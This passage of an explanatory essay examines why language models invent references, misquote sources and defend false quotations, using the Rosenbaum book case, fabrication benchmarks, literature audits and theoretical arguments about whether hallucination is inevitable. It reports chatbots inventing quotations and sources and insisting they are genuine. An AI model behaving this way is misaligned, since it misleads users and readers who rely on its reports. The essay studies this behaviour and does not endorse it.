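# Why language models fabricate and misquote sources, and whether the cause is structural or lies in training

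## The ways a model gets a source wrong, and how models are trained

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing and produces text one word or part of a word at a time. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models, and many people use them to find, summarise and quote sources. The answers are often right, but sometimes the model cites a work that nobody wrote, puts invented words between quotation marks, or attributes to a document a claim it does not contain. These errors are commonly called hallucinations, though the term also covers many errors unrelated to sources.

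On May 12, 2026, the author and filmmaker Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how artificial intelligence affects what people believe. A week later the New York Times reported that the parts of the book it had reviewed contained more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotations (the story also ran in the Miami Herald as *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up by AI*). Rosenbaum admitted this. He had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing, as the book's acknowledgments disclosed. In October, in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) said that 26 quotations did not hold up.

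### Four errors, and insistence

A *fabricated reference* is a citation to a work that does not exist. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list. According to The Daily Beast's *Author Busted Using Fake AI-Generated Quotes in Book Critiquing AI*, AI had made up some of the books on it.

A *metadata error* is a citation that refers to a real work but gives the wrong author, year, journal or identifier. Examples are a citation with a misspelled author name and one with another article's DOI, the permanent number that publishers assign to an article.

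A *misquotation* is text in quotation marks that does not appear in the source. Rosenbaum's book quoted the technology journalist Kara Swisher comparing a language model to a mirror in three polished sentences, but she told the Times that she had never said them.

A *misreport* attributes to a real source a claim that the source does not support, with or without quotation marks. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) gives an example from a 1985 audit. Medical authors had written that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, and had cited sources that never mention the syndrome.

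These errors can occur together or separately. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett told the Times that two quotations attributed to her book *How Emotions Are Made* do not appear in it and are also wrong, so the passage both misquoted and misreported her. Half of the quotation attributed to the philosopher Lee McIntyre was genuine. He did not recognise the other half as his wording but found the idea in keeping with his work, so it was a misquotation but hardly a misreport. Meredith Broussard did say the words attributed to her, but in a 2023 radio interview, not in *Artificial Unintelligence*, the book that Rosenbaum cited. That is still a misquotation because the named source does not contain the words.

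Newsrooms have made the same mistake. Futurism's *New York Times Issues Stern Warning About AI Use* describes a correction in which the Times admitted that a remark it attributed to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre was an AI summary of his views that the tool had presented as a quotation. The technology site Ars Technica withdrew an article and apologised to Scott Shambaugh for false quotations, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

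*Insistence* is separate from the four errors and may follow any of them. For example, a user might ask whether the Swisher quotation is genuine, and the chatbot might say that it is and add a date and a venue. This defence may well have a different cause from the original error, because the model is now responding to an objection and its own earlier answer rather than just the initial request. Fixing one problem may therefore not fix the other.

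### Why a check that catches one error misses another

Rosenbaum's book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum says the editing caught dead links, false DOIs and quotations without any source, but missed errors that read well. He is defending his own book, but his account fits what the usual checks can detect.

| Check | Fabricated reference | Metadata error | Misquotation | Misreport |
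|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the link or DOI open the cited work? | Caught | Caught only if the link or DOI is the faulty part | Missed | Missed |
| Does a catalogue list a work with this author, title and year? | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Do the quoted words occur in the cited work? | Caught, as there is no text to search | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Does the cited passage support the claim? | Caught, as there is no passage | Missed | Missed if the sense is right | Caught |

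The two checks in the upper rows are quick, but a reference can pass both while everything said about the work is false. Searching for the exact words takes longer because someone has to obtain the full text, and it doesn't work for paraphrases. To find a misreport, a person or program has to read the passage and compare it with the claim, but that reader has no particular reason to notice a wrong year.

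Editors also check whether a sentence sounds right, a test the table leaves out. Rosenbaum told Ars Technica, according to Futurism's *Man Humiliated by His AI Use Says He Just Can't Quit*, that they looked at a passage, it looked right, they double-checked it, and they still made a mistake. Plausibility is a poor test for text from a language model, since the model produces likely-sounding text. The McIntyre quotation would have passed, and McIntyre himself found it mostly acceptable. Asking the person quoted works better but has limits. McIntyre could say only that he had never, to his knowledge, used the phrase, and one of the quotations that the Times queried came from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency, whom no outside reader could ask.

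### How often people misreport their sources

Human authors misreport sources too, so a model's error rate means little without a human rate to compare it with. The most thorough human figures come from medicine, where researchers since the 1980s have sampled published articles, opened the works cited and judged whether each one supports the sentence that cites it. These researchers call any claim with a reference attached a quotation, so their "quotation error" is a misreport, and their "citation error" is a metadata error.

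Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, pooled 28 such audits and estimated that 25.4% of references contained errors. In 11.9% of references the error was major, meaning that the source did not support the claim at all. Ten years later, Baethge and Jergas repeated the analysis with 46 audits covering 32,074 quotations. The estimated error rate fell to 16.9% (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%), with major errors in 8.0% of all quotations.

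The difference comes from how the two analyses calculated the rate, not from an improvement in accuracy. An article cites the same reference about one and a half times on average, so dividing the errors by the number of references gives a higher rate than dividing them by the number of citing sentences. The earlier analysis mostly divided by references, while the later one divided by citing sentences and estimated their number where an audit had not recorded it. When Baethge and Jergas applied the new method to the original 28 audits, they got 17.0%. They found no trend in the error rate for quotations published between 1984 and 2022, a period that ends around the time ChatGPT appeared.

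Total error rates in the 2015 set ranged from 6.7% to 83% across individual audits. Some of this variation comes from raters' judgement. Raters agree fairly well on whether there is an error, but their agreement on minor errors was low in the one audit that measured it separately. Evidence from other fields suggests similar rates. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of eight psychology journals in which 81.2% of 3,347 citations were accurate, and another of 250 citations in high-influence journals such as *Nature* and *Science* in which 25% had errors.

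So a model that misreports one source in ten does not obviously do worse than a medical author. These audits offer no baseline for the other errors. Jergas and Baethge excluded any reference so faulty that the auditors could not find the source, which would have removed fabricated references from their figures. Such references did exist before chatbots. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) opens with a warning from F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that cited sources are "occasionally even imaginary", but this doesn't establish a rate. Rosenbaum's 26 bad quotations can't be compared with the 16.9% either, because the total for his book, more than 400, counts citations rather than quotations.

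The human rate also matters because models train on what people have written. Baethge and Jergas point out that AI may pass on the errors in that writing. Some of a model's misreports will therefore be copies of human mistakes.

### How developers train a model, and where its answers come from

Training begins with *pretraining*. Developers gather a very large amount of text and cut it into word-pieces called tokens. The model is a neural network, a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. For any stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose the text so far is "Lisa Feldman Barrett, *How Emotions Are*", and the next word in the training text is "Made". If the model gave "Made" a probability of 0.6, the penalty is −log 0.6, or about 0.5; at a probability of 0.01, it is about 4.6. An automatic procedure then adjusts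 the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the whole body of text. *Next-token prediction* means making the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) as small as possible, where xₜ is the token at position t and the bar means "given what came before".

The result is a *base model*, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add four more questions, because exam papers list questions one after another. In *post-training*, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, people's preferences between answers, and rewards for results that a program can check, such as the solution to an arithmetic problem.

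To generate text, a language model calculates probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same process produces quotations. An opening quotation mark does not by itself start a search for the original wording.

A model can draw the material for an answer from two places. *Parametric memory* is what the weights retain of the training text. The weights are numbers fitted to all the texts together. The model can use them to reproduce some passages word for word and others only roughly, usually without any record of which document a statement came from. The *context window* is the text the model can read while it answers: the user's question, the conversation so far, and any documents supplied by the user or the software. *Retrieval* means searching for documents, on the web or in a database, and placing them in the context window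 before the model answers. A model that works from memory alone can commit all four errors. With the right document in the context window, it has much less occasion to invent a reference, but it can still misquote or misreport the document.

Rosenbaum's case could involve both routes. The Swisher quotation looks invented from memory. But Rosenbaum writes that the AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. If so, the model altered text it had been given. The published facts do not show which route produced each of the 26.

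### What "structural" can mean

"Structural" has at least three meanings when it describes the cause of such errors, and each leads to different expectations about what would help.

"Structural" can refer to the *architecture*, the design of the network. On this view, models get sources wrong because, for instance, knowledge and fluency share the same weights and no part of the network keeps a record of sources. Better data or different rewards should then still leave some errors until the design changes. Adding a component, such as a document store from which the system copies passages exactly, should help a good deal.

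"Structural" can also refer to the training objective. Next-token prediction penalises a model for departing from its training text, with no separate term for whether a statement is true or a reference is real. If this is the cause, base models should show the failure clearly, and more pretraining of the same kind should reduce it only to the extent that the model learns more. The same network trained on a different objective could avoid the failure. Researchers would then need to measure how far post-training can override the effects of pretraining.

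In its strongest sense, "structural" means a *mathematical limit*, a proof that every model of a certain class must make some errors, whatever its design and training. Such a proof may not establish whether the unavoidable error rate is one in three or one in a million. It also applies only where its assumptions hold. For example, a proof that assumes the model always answers does not apply to a model that may decline to answer.

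The opposing view is that fabrication is a training problem, which different data, rewards or scoring could remove without changing the kind of model. This view overlaps with the one that blames the training objective, since an objective is part of training. Here, though, the remedy is to keep next-token prediction and change the training data and later rewards, rather than to replace next-token prediction itself. If this view is right, models of similar design should differ according to how developers trained them, and rewarding a model for admitting ignorance should reduce fabrication without a heavy loss of correct answers. Fabrication rates do vary widely between models, which fits this view, but models also differ in size and training data.

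The causes may also be mixed. If new training rewards removed two thirds of the fabricated references, a training problem would explain those two thirds, but the remaining third would still need an explanation. Some remedies would work whatever the cause, so their success wouldn't help identify it. For example, a program could check every quotation against its source and delete any that don't match.

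## How often models invent references when they answer from memory

Researchers measure fabrication by asking a model for references without web access, then looking them up. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested models from eight developers, released between March 2023 and May 2026. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers in ten fields, from cardiology to public health, and replaced one reference in each with a placeholder. They then gave each model the passages and asked for the complete missing references: title, authors, journal, year, and either a DOI or an ID from PubMed, the US index of biomedical literature. A program searched for every title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and a person reviewed each close match.

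| Outcome | What it means | Share of 24,518 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | No index lists a work with this title | 55.4% |
| Verifiable | The title is real, and an identifier leads to that work | 30.9% |
| Partial match | The title is real, but no identifier leads to it | 12.0% |
| Declined | The model refused to supply a reference | 1.7% |

The overall rate of 55.4% is a poor guide to any one model. Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated references 10.2% of the time, while Ministral 3B, a very small model from the French developer Mistral, did so 98.4% of the time. The five models first released in 2026 had a combined rate of 35.3%, but they also varied widely: 10.2% for Opus 4.8, 14.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 18.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, 40.2% for xAI's Grok 4.3 and 71.4% for Mistral Small. Mistral Small alone accounts for about half of the fabrications in that group.

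The passages may also be harder than an ordinary request. In 50 of the 69, the reference that the team removed was a published fabrication, so there was no original to recall. The model could still succeed by naming any real paper, because the scoring ignored whether the paper supported the passage. But if somebody once cited an invented source for a sentence, a suitable real one may well be hard to recall. Topaz and colleagues report no separate rates for the two kinds of passage.

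Using those 50 passages did let the researchers check whether models copy fabrications already in circulation. The models rarely did, and generally invented a new reference to fill the same gap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' titles had an average similarity of 0.34 to the published fabrications, and the identifiers almost never matched.

### A real paper with the wrong authors

A verifiable reference can still contain metadata errors. Among the 7,581 verifiable references, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. A list that stopped early with "et al." still counted as right if the names before it were correct and in order. In the incorrect lists, the model typically gave the right first author and then invented the coauthors.

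Topaz and colleagues did not test why. A plausible reason is that writers usually refer to a paper by its first author, as in "Smith et al.", so the first author's name appears near the paper's subject in many texts, while the fourth author's name appears mostly in full reference lists. Models do even worse on identifiers, since almost nothing in a title helps to predict a string of digits. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and the heart, but with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper.

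Across all models, 14.9% of responses got the title, identifier, journal, year and authors all right. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, did so in 54.6% of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 19.9%. Checking only the links would hide this difference, because Sonnet 4.5 found real papers almost as often as Opus 4.6 (76.6% of responses against 77.6%). Sonnet 4.5 fell behind because it got the authors right in 28.7% of its verifiable references, against 78.7% for Opus 4.6.

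### What the refusals of Claude Opus 4.8 achieved

Opus 4.8 had a low fabrication rate largely because it declined 52.1% of prompts, saying it could not supply reliable bibliographic information. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9%, and every other model declined less than 3%. When Opus 4.8 did answer, its fabrication rate was 21.3%.

If Opus 4.8 had declined mainly when it would otherwise have invented something, its remaining answers should have contained a smaller share of fabrications than those of a model that nearly always answers. Opus 4.6 answered 99.7% of prompts and fabricated about 19% of those answers. Per prompt, Opus 4.8 produced 45% fewer fabricated references than Opus 4.6, but also 55% fewer verifiable ones. The comparison is rough, because the two models may know different amounts of the literature and Opus 4.8 gave only 382 responses, but it offers no sign that Opus 4.8 declined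 mainly when it would have fabricated. The refusals still help users who would rather have no reference than a false one.

### Why other tests give different rates

An early study by Walters and Wilder (2023) found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated, according to Naser's summary in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026). Naser also audited 69,557 references from ten models, mostly smaller and cheaper ones, in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language technology, and found fabrication rates from 11.4% to 56.8%. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to list references in 40 fields of computer science and found rates from 14.2% to 94.9%.

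Several models appear in more than one test, so comparing a single model's results across tests shows how much the method matters. The table gives the percentage of references that each test counted as fabricated.

| Model | Topaz and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Naser, strict rule | Naser, looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 43.9 | 14.2 | 28.9 | 14.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.1 | 45.8 | 33.5 | 11.8 |
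| Llama 4 Scout | 81.4 | not tested | 49.4 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.4 | not tested | 45.3 | 16.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.7 | not tested | 56.8 | 22.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.6 | 59.5 | not tested | not tested |

The rates differ partly because the requests differ. A model asked to list references on computer vision can pick the most famous papers in the field, but it has much less choice when asked to supply a missing citation in a particular sentence. This probably explains most of the rise in DeepSeek's rate of invented references from 14.2% to 43.9%, though the subject changes too.

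The number of references requested may also matter. In GhostCite, Xu and colleagues required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references at a time, and GPT-5 fabricated 50.9% of them. Naser let the models decide how many to give, and the best performer, the smaller GPT-5-mini, supplied fewer than half as many as GPT-4o-mini. A model that stops when it runs out of papers it knows will have a lower fabrication rate. However, Xu and colleagues found no consistent difference between lists of 10 and lists of 30, though even the lists of 10 had a fixed length that the models had to fill.

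The definition of "fabricated" matters most in Naser's audit. Topaz and colleagues, like Xu and colleagues, call a reference fabricated only if its title matches no real work. Naser instead scores each reference out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and counts any reference below 80 as hallucinated. A reference with a perfect title, invented authors and the wrong year scores 60, so it counts as hallucinated in Naser's audit but as a metadata error under the terms used here.

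Of the references that Naser counts as hallucinated, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. He had another language model search the web for 75 references from that band, and it judged 71 real. Accepting the whole band as real, the looser rule in the table, lowers the range to 9.3%–23.8%. Only 6.0% of the supposed hallucinations had no detectable resemblance to any indexed work. The strict figures are therefore better read as a rate of faulty references of all kinds.

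GhostCite has a different complication, because half of its requests had web search and step-by-step reasoning switched on. These settings had no consistent effect, which would be surprising if the models had actually searched. Xu and colleagues caution that the settings, which they applied through an outside service, may not have activated the developers' own search tools. Their count of fabrications otherwise seems sound, since they checked 400 by hand and confirmed 392.

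Models' rankings also differ from test to test. Haiku 4.5 came last of ten in Naser's audit but fabricated less than DeepSeek-V3.1 in the biomedical test, partly because it declined some prompts. Anyone choosing a model for the accuracy of its references would need a test that resembles the intended use.

### Telling a fabrication from a slip in published papers

These experiments measure what models produce before anyone checks it. To learn which errors remain after checking, researchers have to search the published literature, which also contains mistakes made by people.

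An ordinary mistake in a reference leaves most of the details correct, so readers can still find the work. Xu and colleagues found a 2021 paper citing "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", a title that appears in no index, but the listed authors and conference led them to a real paper with a much longer title. By contrast, a 2025 paper cited "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, and none of the details led to a real work.

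A convincing fabricated reference combines details that point to different real sources. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, examine a reference to an article that does not exist. Its three named authors are real and have published together, and the first has published on the subject. The volume number fits the year, and the DOI begins the way that journal's DOIs do.

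Xu and colleagues ran 2.2 million references from 56,381 computer-science papers through their software, which flagged 2,530. Sixteen assistants spent about a month checking these and found that 1,301 were valid, 490 pointed to websites or other non-academic sources, and 136 were real works with faulty details. They could not trace the other 603. An untraceable reference is not necessarily invented, since some internal reports and small regional journals appear in no index.

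Topaz began studying invented references after submitting one himself. He told the Chinese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked all the references because he knew the danger, but a journal editor still found one that did not exist. His team then audited 2.47 million open-access biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, and reported the results in a letter to The Lancet in May 2026.

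The audit's software compared references with the same four indexes as the later model test. According to dpa-AFX's *Study Finds Sharp Rise In Fake References In Medical Research Papers* (2026), the audit counted a reference as fake if it appeared in none of them, and as an error if the work was real but the details were wrong. A language model helped set aside harmless differences such as shortened titles, and human reviewers validated the results. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that the team flagged 4,046 of 97.1 million references as fabricated, in 2,810 papers.

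The share of PubMed-indexed papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The 2023 figure is the closest thing to a human baseline, which older audits of medical citations lacked, because many papers published that year were submitted before chatbots were in common use.

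Topaz's team reports that the system is 91% accurate. But according to Practical Neurology, the validation measured how many flagged references were truly fabricated, not how many fabrications the system missed. The audit also left out references without a PubMed identifier.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 111 million references from 2.5 million papers without judging any reference individually. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers before peer review, and PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles. Their software searched for each title in two large indexes and matched 95.1%. It then discarded entries that were not academic works, corrected titles it had misread, and searched for the remainder in Google Scholar.

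Some references can't be matched because of odd formatting or gaps in the indexes. Zhao and colleagues found that the unmatched share held roughly steady until late 2022 and then rose. They treat the earlier level as the normal rate of human and software error, and count only the excess as hallucinated. Typing errors therefore don't inflate the estimate unless people started making more of them in 2023.

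By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. Projecting to the end of the year gives a total of 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025.

The two audits' estimates for biomedicine differ by more than the researchers' caution would suggest. Zhao and colleagues' figure of 0.27% is 27 in every 10,000 references. The Lancet audit, as 林 reports it, found 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in early 2026. At about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 1.4 in every 10,000 references, almost twenty times lower, even though it covers a later period. A likely reason is that invented references often have no PubMed number, so the Lancet audit misses them. Zhao and colleagues' method could overcount if authors have begun to cite more real works that the indexes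 lack. Both audits show a sharp increase, but the true rate could lie anywhere between their estimates.

Neither audit observed anyone using a chatbot. Topaz's team names paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) and deliberate misconduct as other possible causes. Zhao and colleagues have stronger evidence that language models are a cause, because they found more of these references in papers whose wording shows more signs of AI writing. Nobody knows what share of published references came from a model, so we can't estimate from the audits how often models fabricate references in everyday use.

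### More errors on obscure subjects and in smaller models

Results are more consistent on when models fabricate references than on how often they do. In GhostCite, the average fabrication rate was 28.8% for computational linguistics, which developers of language models know well and constantly write about, and 80.2% for digital libraries. Naser found rates of 26.6% for language technology and 50.1% for structural engineering, where most research is behind paywalls.

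Fields differ in many ways, so an experiment by Linardon and colleagues, which Naser summarises, is better evidence than a comparison between fields. It tested only GPT-4o, and only on mental health. As the theory of rare facts predicts, the fabrication rate was higher for less familiar conditions, at 28% to 29% for conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder, compared with 6% for major depression.

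References with recent dates are also more often invalid. In GhostCite, 27.6% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025. The 2025 figure is hardly a fair test, because the models had finished most or all of their training before those papers appeared. But the rate also climbs steadily in the years before 2025, and newer papers have had less time to be cited.

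Smaller models do worse. In the biomedical test, every developer that supplied several sizes got the fewest verifiable references from its smallest model. Alibaba's Qwen3 rose from 0.9% with 8 billion weights to 12.9% with 235 billion, and Meta's Llama 4 rose from 2.2% with the smaller Scout to 36.5% with Maverick. Naser's audit shows the same order for Llama 4 and for the two small versions of GPT-5, under both the strict and the looser rule. A larger network has more room to store names and titles that appear only a few times in its training text.

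Yet a model's size and how new it is explain only part of the variation. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from March 2023, fabricated 61.2% of its biomedical references, while gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released more than two years later, fabricated 78.6%. Among the small models in Naser's audit, Anthropic's Haiku got worse between versions 3.5 and 4.5, while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did much better than GPT-4o-mini. In GhostCite, the fabrication rates of three leading models of 2025 were 21.8% (Claude Sonnet 4), 50.9% (GPT-5) and 59.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro).

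Gaps this wide between broadly comparable products suggest that something in the training matters a good deal, but they don't show what it is. Developers rarely disclose the size of their leading models, and a newer model may know more papers because its training text ends later. Making the weights public seems to make no difference. Naser's averages are 41.3% for models with public weights and 42.3% for the rest.

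Invented references also tend to change from one run to the next. Naser put each request to each model three times, and found a match for 88.9% of the references that came up at least twice but for only 28.6% of those that came up once. Titles that only one model supplied were real 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles that three or more supplied. Models therefore seem mostly to make up a fabricated reference afresh each time, rather than recall a false memory fixed in the weights, which would come back on every run. They do this when asked for references. When Naser asked the same questions without mentioning references, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation.

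The author names in unmatched references also suggest that the references were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues found that these names were less likely than usual to match any real researcher. When they did match one, that researcher had on average 68.8% more publications than authors named in comparable real references.

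## The view that next-token prediction cannot separate reporting from plausible writing

Models differ widely in how often they invent references, but every model in the tests above invented some. One explanation is that they are all trained to predict the next token. The training loss, −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), depends only on the words, so a true report and an invented one can get the same score.

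Suppose a newspaper reports that "in a 2014 article, the historian Anna Keller traced the plague to a grain ship", and a novelist writes the same words about a historian and an article she invented. If a model gives four of the words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6 in both texts, the penalty for those words is −log(0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6), or about 3.0, in each. Training then adjusts the weights to make the sentence more likely in both cases, and nothing in either text shows whether the article exists.

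Models do learn facts from next-token prediction. A real article usually appears in many texts with the same author and title, so a model that has stored those details predicts them better. It can also learn that novels and journals use references differently. But the loss rewards learning whatever details recur, including widely copied mistakes. When the model has not stored the details, the loss still rewards a good guess at what such a reference would look like, and a novelist uses much the same skill to invent one.

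The training text also contains few examples of writers admitting that they don't know something. Published reference lists fill in the authors' names and almost never note that the writer has forgotten one. After "Keller, A.," another name is therefore far more likely than an admission of ignorance.

### One citation, field by field

Suppose a model is writing out the reference for a real paper with five authors. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

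| Field | Chance that it is right, if all earlier fields are | Chance that everything so far is right |
|---|---|---|
| First author | 90% | 90% |
| Second author | 60% | 54% |
| Third author | 60% | 32% |
| Fourth author | 60% | 19% |
| Fifth author | 60% | 12% |
| Journal | 95% | 11% |
| Year | 90% | 10% |

If a model has a 90% chance of getting the first of five authors right and a 60% chance for each of the others, the whole list has about a 12% chance of being right (0.9 × 0.6⁴). The reader sees five plausible names and can't tell that the first was much more likely to be right than the rest. An early mistake also affects later names, because the model predicts each name from those already written. After a wrong second author, it may well continue with that person's usual collaborators, so the finished list looks coherent.

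Having the software always take the likeliest name, instead of choosing at random, would not help much. If that name is right 60% of the time, the software will still be wrong in the other 40%. The 60% is a sign of doubt, but it is lost once the software has picked a name. Whether a model can use such internal signals is a separate question.

Real errors are less independent than those in the table, since a model that has learned a paper well has probably learned most of its authors. Claude Opus 4.6 got most of the author lists right in its verifiable biomedical references, so a model first trained on next-token prediction can be fairly accurate. The loss helps explain why a model supplies a name when it hasn't stored the right one, but how often this happens depends on what it has stored.

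### The "bullshit" argument

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) base a philosophical argument on the same feature in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, while a bullshitter may happen to say something true. In a passage quoted on the linguistics blog Language Log, Frankfurt writes that the bullshitter deceives his audience about his "enterprise", by appearing to report how things are when he is doing something else.

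Hicks and colleagues distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. They consider ChatGPT's output at least soft bullshit, and arguably hard in some cases, mainly because developers design such models to produce convincing text rather than to represent the world. They therefore object to the word "hallucination", because it suggests that a system that normally perceives the world has misperceived it.

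They also doubt that connecting a model to a database would help. The official *Correction* to the paper says that training a model on the database merely makes it more or less likely to produce certain words. That fairly describes further training, but the argument doesn't cover software that places a database entry in the context window or copies it into the answer without any prediction.

Fisher's reply, *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (2024), accepts part of the charge. Fisher argues that a model can bullshit, in the sense that it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. But it need not do so if it has suitable guardrails, so the tendency depends on how a particular model is made. Another reply, *When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"*, rejects the term because, on its reading, Frankfurt's account presupposes a speaker who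 can know and believe things, and a language model cannot.

Fisher's objection matters more for the accuracy of references. A thermometer does not care about the temperature, but it can still be reliable. Likewise, a model may not care about truth and still contain a great deal of correct information, because that information helps it predict text. If indifference to truth is built into every such model, it applies equally to Claude Opus 4.8 and Ministral 3B, so it cannot explain why one fabricated far fewer references than the other.

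### A proof that every model must make some errors

Other researchers have tried to prove that models must hallucinate whatever their design. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, a different team from the one behind GhostCite, start from these premises:

- A language model is a computable function. It takes any string of text and, after a finite calculation, returns another.
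- A "formal world" contains exactly one correct answer to every possible string. A function f gives these answers.
- A model learns f only from examples of prompts and their correct answers. It may have any finite number of them.
- A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one string wrong.

No training procedure can produce a model that answers perfectly for every possible f. The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor introduced to compare infinite sets. We can number all the models 0, 1, 2 and so on, counting each stage of a model's training separately, and number all possible prompts in the same way. We then define f so that the correct answer to prompt 0 differs from model 0's answer, the correct answer to prompt 1 differs from model 1's answer, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one prompt wrong for this f.

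A small change gives every model infinitely many errors. If the correct answer to prompt 10 differs from the answers of models 0 to 10, and every other prompt follows the same rule, then model 10 is wrong on prompt 10 and every prompt after it. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli conclude that no computable model can avoid hallucinating, and that no model can eliminate the problem by checking its own answers.

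The proof is valid, but its relevance to citations is doubtful, because its "correct" answers are correct only in that they differ from the models' outputs. If prompt 17 asked who wrote a certain paper, the correct author would be anyone model 17 did not name, whereas the real author of a paper doesn't depend on a model's output.

The premises also apply to many programs that aren't language models. A library catalogue program that returns some text for every query is a computable function too, so it also "hallucinates" in this sense. Yet it can give the right author for every book it lists, because the list is finite and someone has entered it. The limit can't explain why a chatbot invents books and the catalogue doesn't, since it applies equally to both.

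Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli acknowledge that their analysis does not account for errors on problems within a model's computational reach. Their examples of problems beyond that reach include listing every string of a given length and deciding whether some of a set of integers add up to a given total. Both may need enormous amounts of calculation, whereas recalling an author's name needs very little. The three researchers also note that their theorem does not apply to a model with access to outside knowledge, and that a model does not hallucinate if it never answers.

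Some later writers leave out these limits. Cossio's *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the theorem to have "profound practical implications" for deployed models, and concludes that developers should aim to reduce hallucination because they cannot eliminate it. But the theorem gives no error rate, so it can't show how far developers could reduce hallucination. Retrieval and human checking, which the survey recommends, may well be good remedies regardless.

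### How infinitely many errors can be negligible

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem but dispute its importance. They allow each prompt a set of acceptable answers instead of only one, and prove a slightly stronger negative result, that for some assignment of acceptable answers, every computable model fails on infinitely many prompts. They then prove that for any assignment, a suitable training method with enough good data can make the probability of an error arbitrarily small.

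Both results can hold because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability of being asked. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers only the first 20 questions correctly gets infinitely many wrong, but users ask one of those later questions only about once in a million times.

The positive result also requires that the training prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts users will send later, and that the training answers be acceptable (it is essentially enough for the most common answer to each prompt to be acceptable). There must also be enough examples, and the number needed can be enormous. Suzuki and colleagues prove the theorem with a program called Rote Memorizer, which stores every training prompt and answer and returns an empty string for any new prompt.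 Its training data must include nearly all the prompts up to a certain length. With an alphabet of 27 characters, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ different prompts of 20 characters.

Nobody could build a useful chatbot like that, and Suzuki and colleagues don't propose it. They avoid assumptions about language so that their result applies in the same setting as the negative theorem, and they note that realistic assumptions would reduce the amount of data needed. They conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument.

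That seems right, but it leaves most of the causal question open. "Algorithm" here covers the network's design, the loss and the later training, so the result isn't evidence for one of them over another as the cause. It also doesn't show that a network trained by next-token prediction could reach a negligible error rate from the text that exists. A separate lower bound, on errors about facts that appear rarely in training, doesn't rely on diagonalisation.

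### Two other arguments for inevitability

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for the limit inside the model. He treats components of the network as bidders in an auction, each with private knowledge and a stake in the answer, and asks for four things at once:

- Truthfulness: each component does best by reporting its knowledge accurately, whatever the others do.
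- Conservation: the components' contributions balance to zero, so that combining them creates no confidence beyond what they supplied.
- Participation: no component with relevant knowledge loses by taking part.
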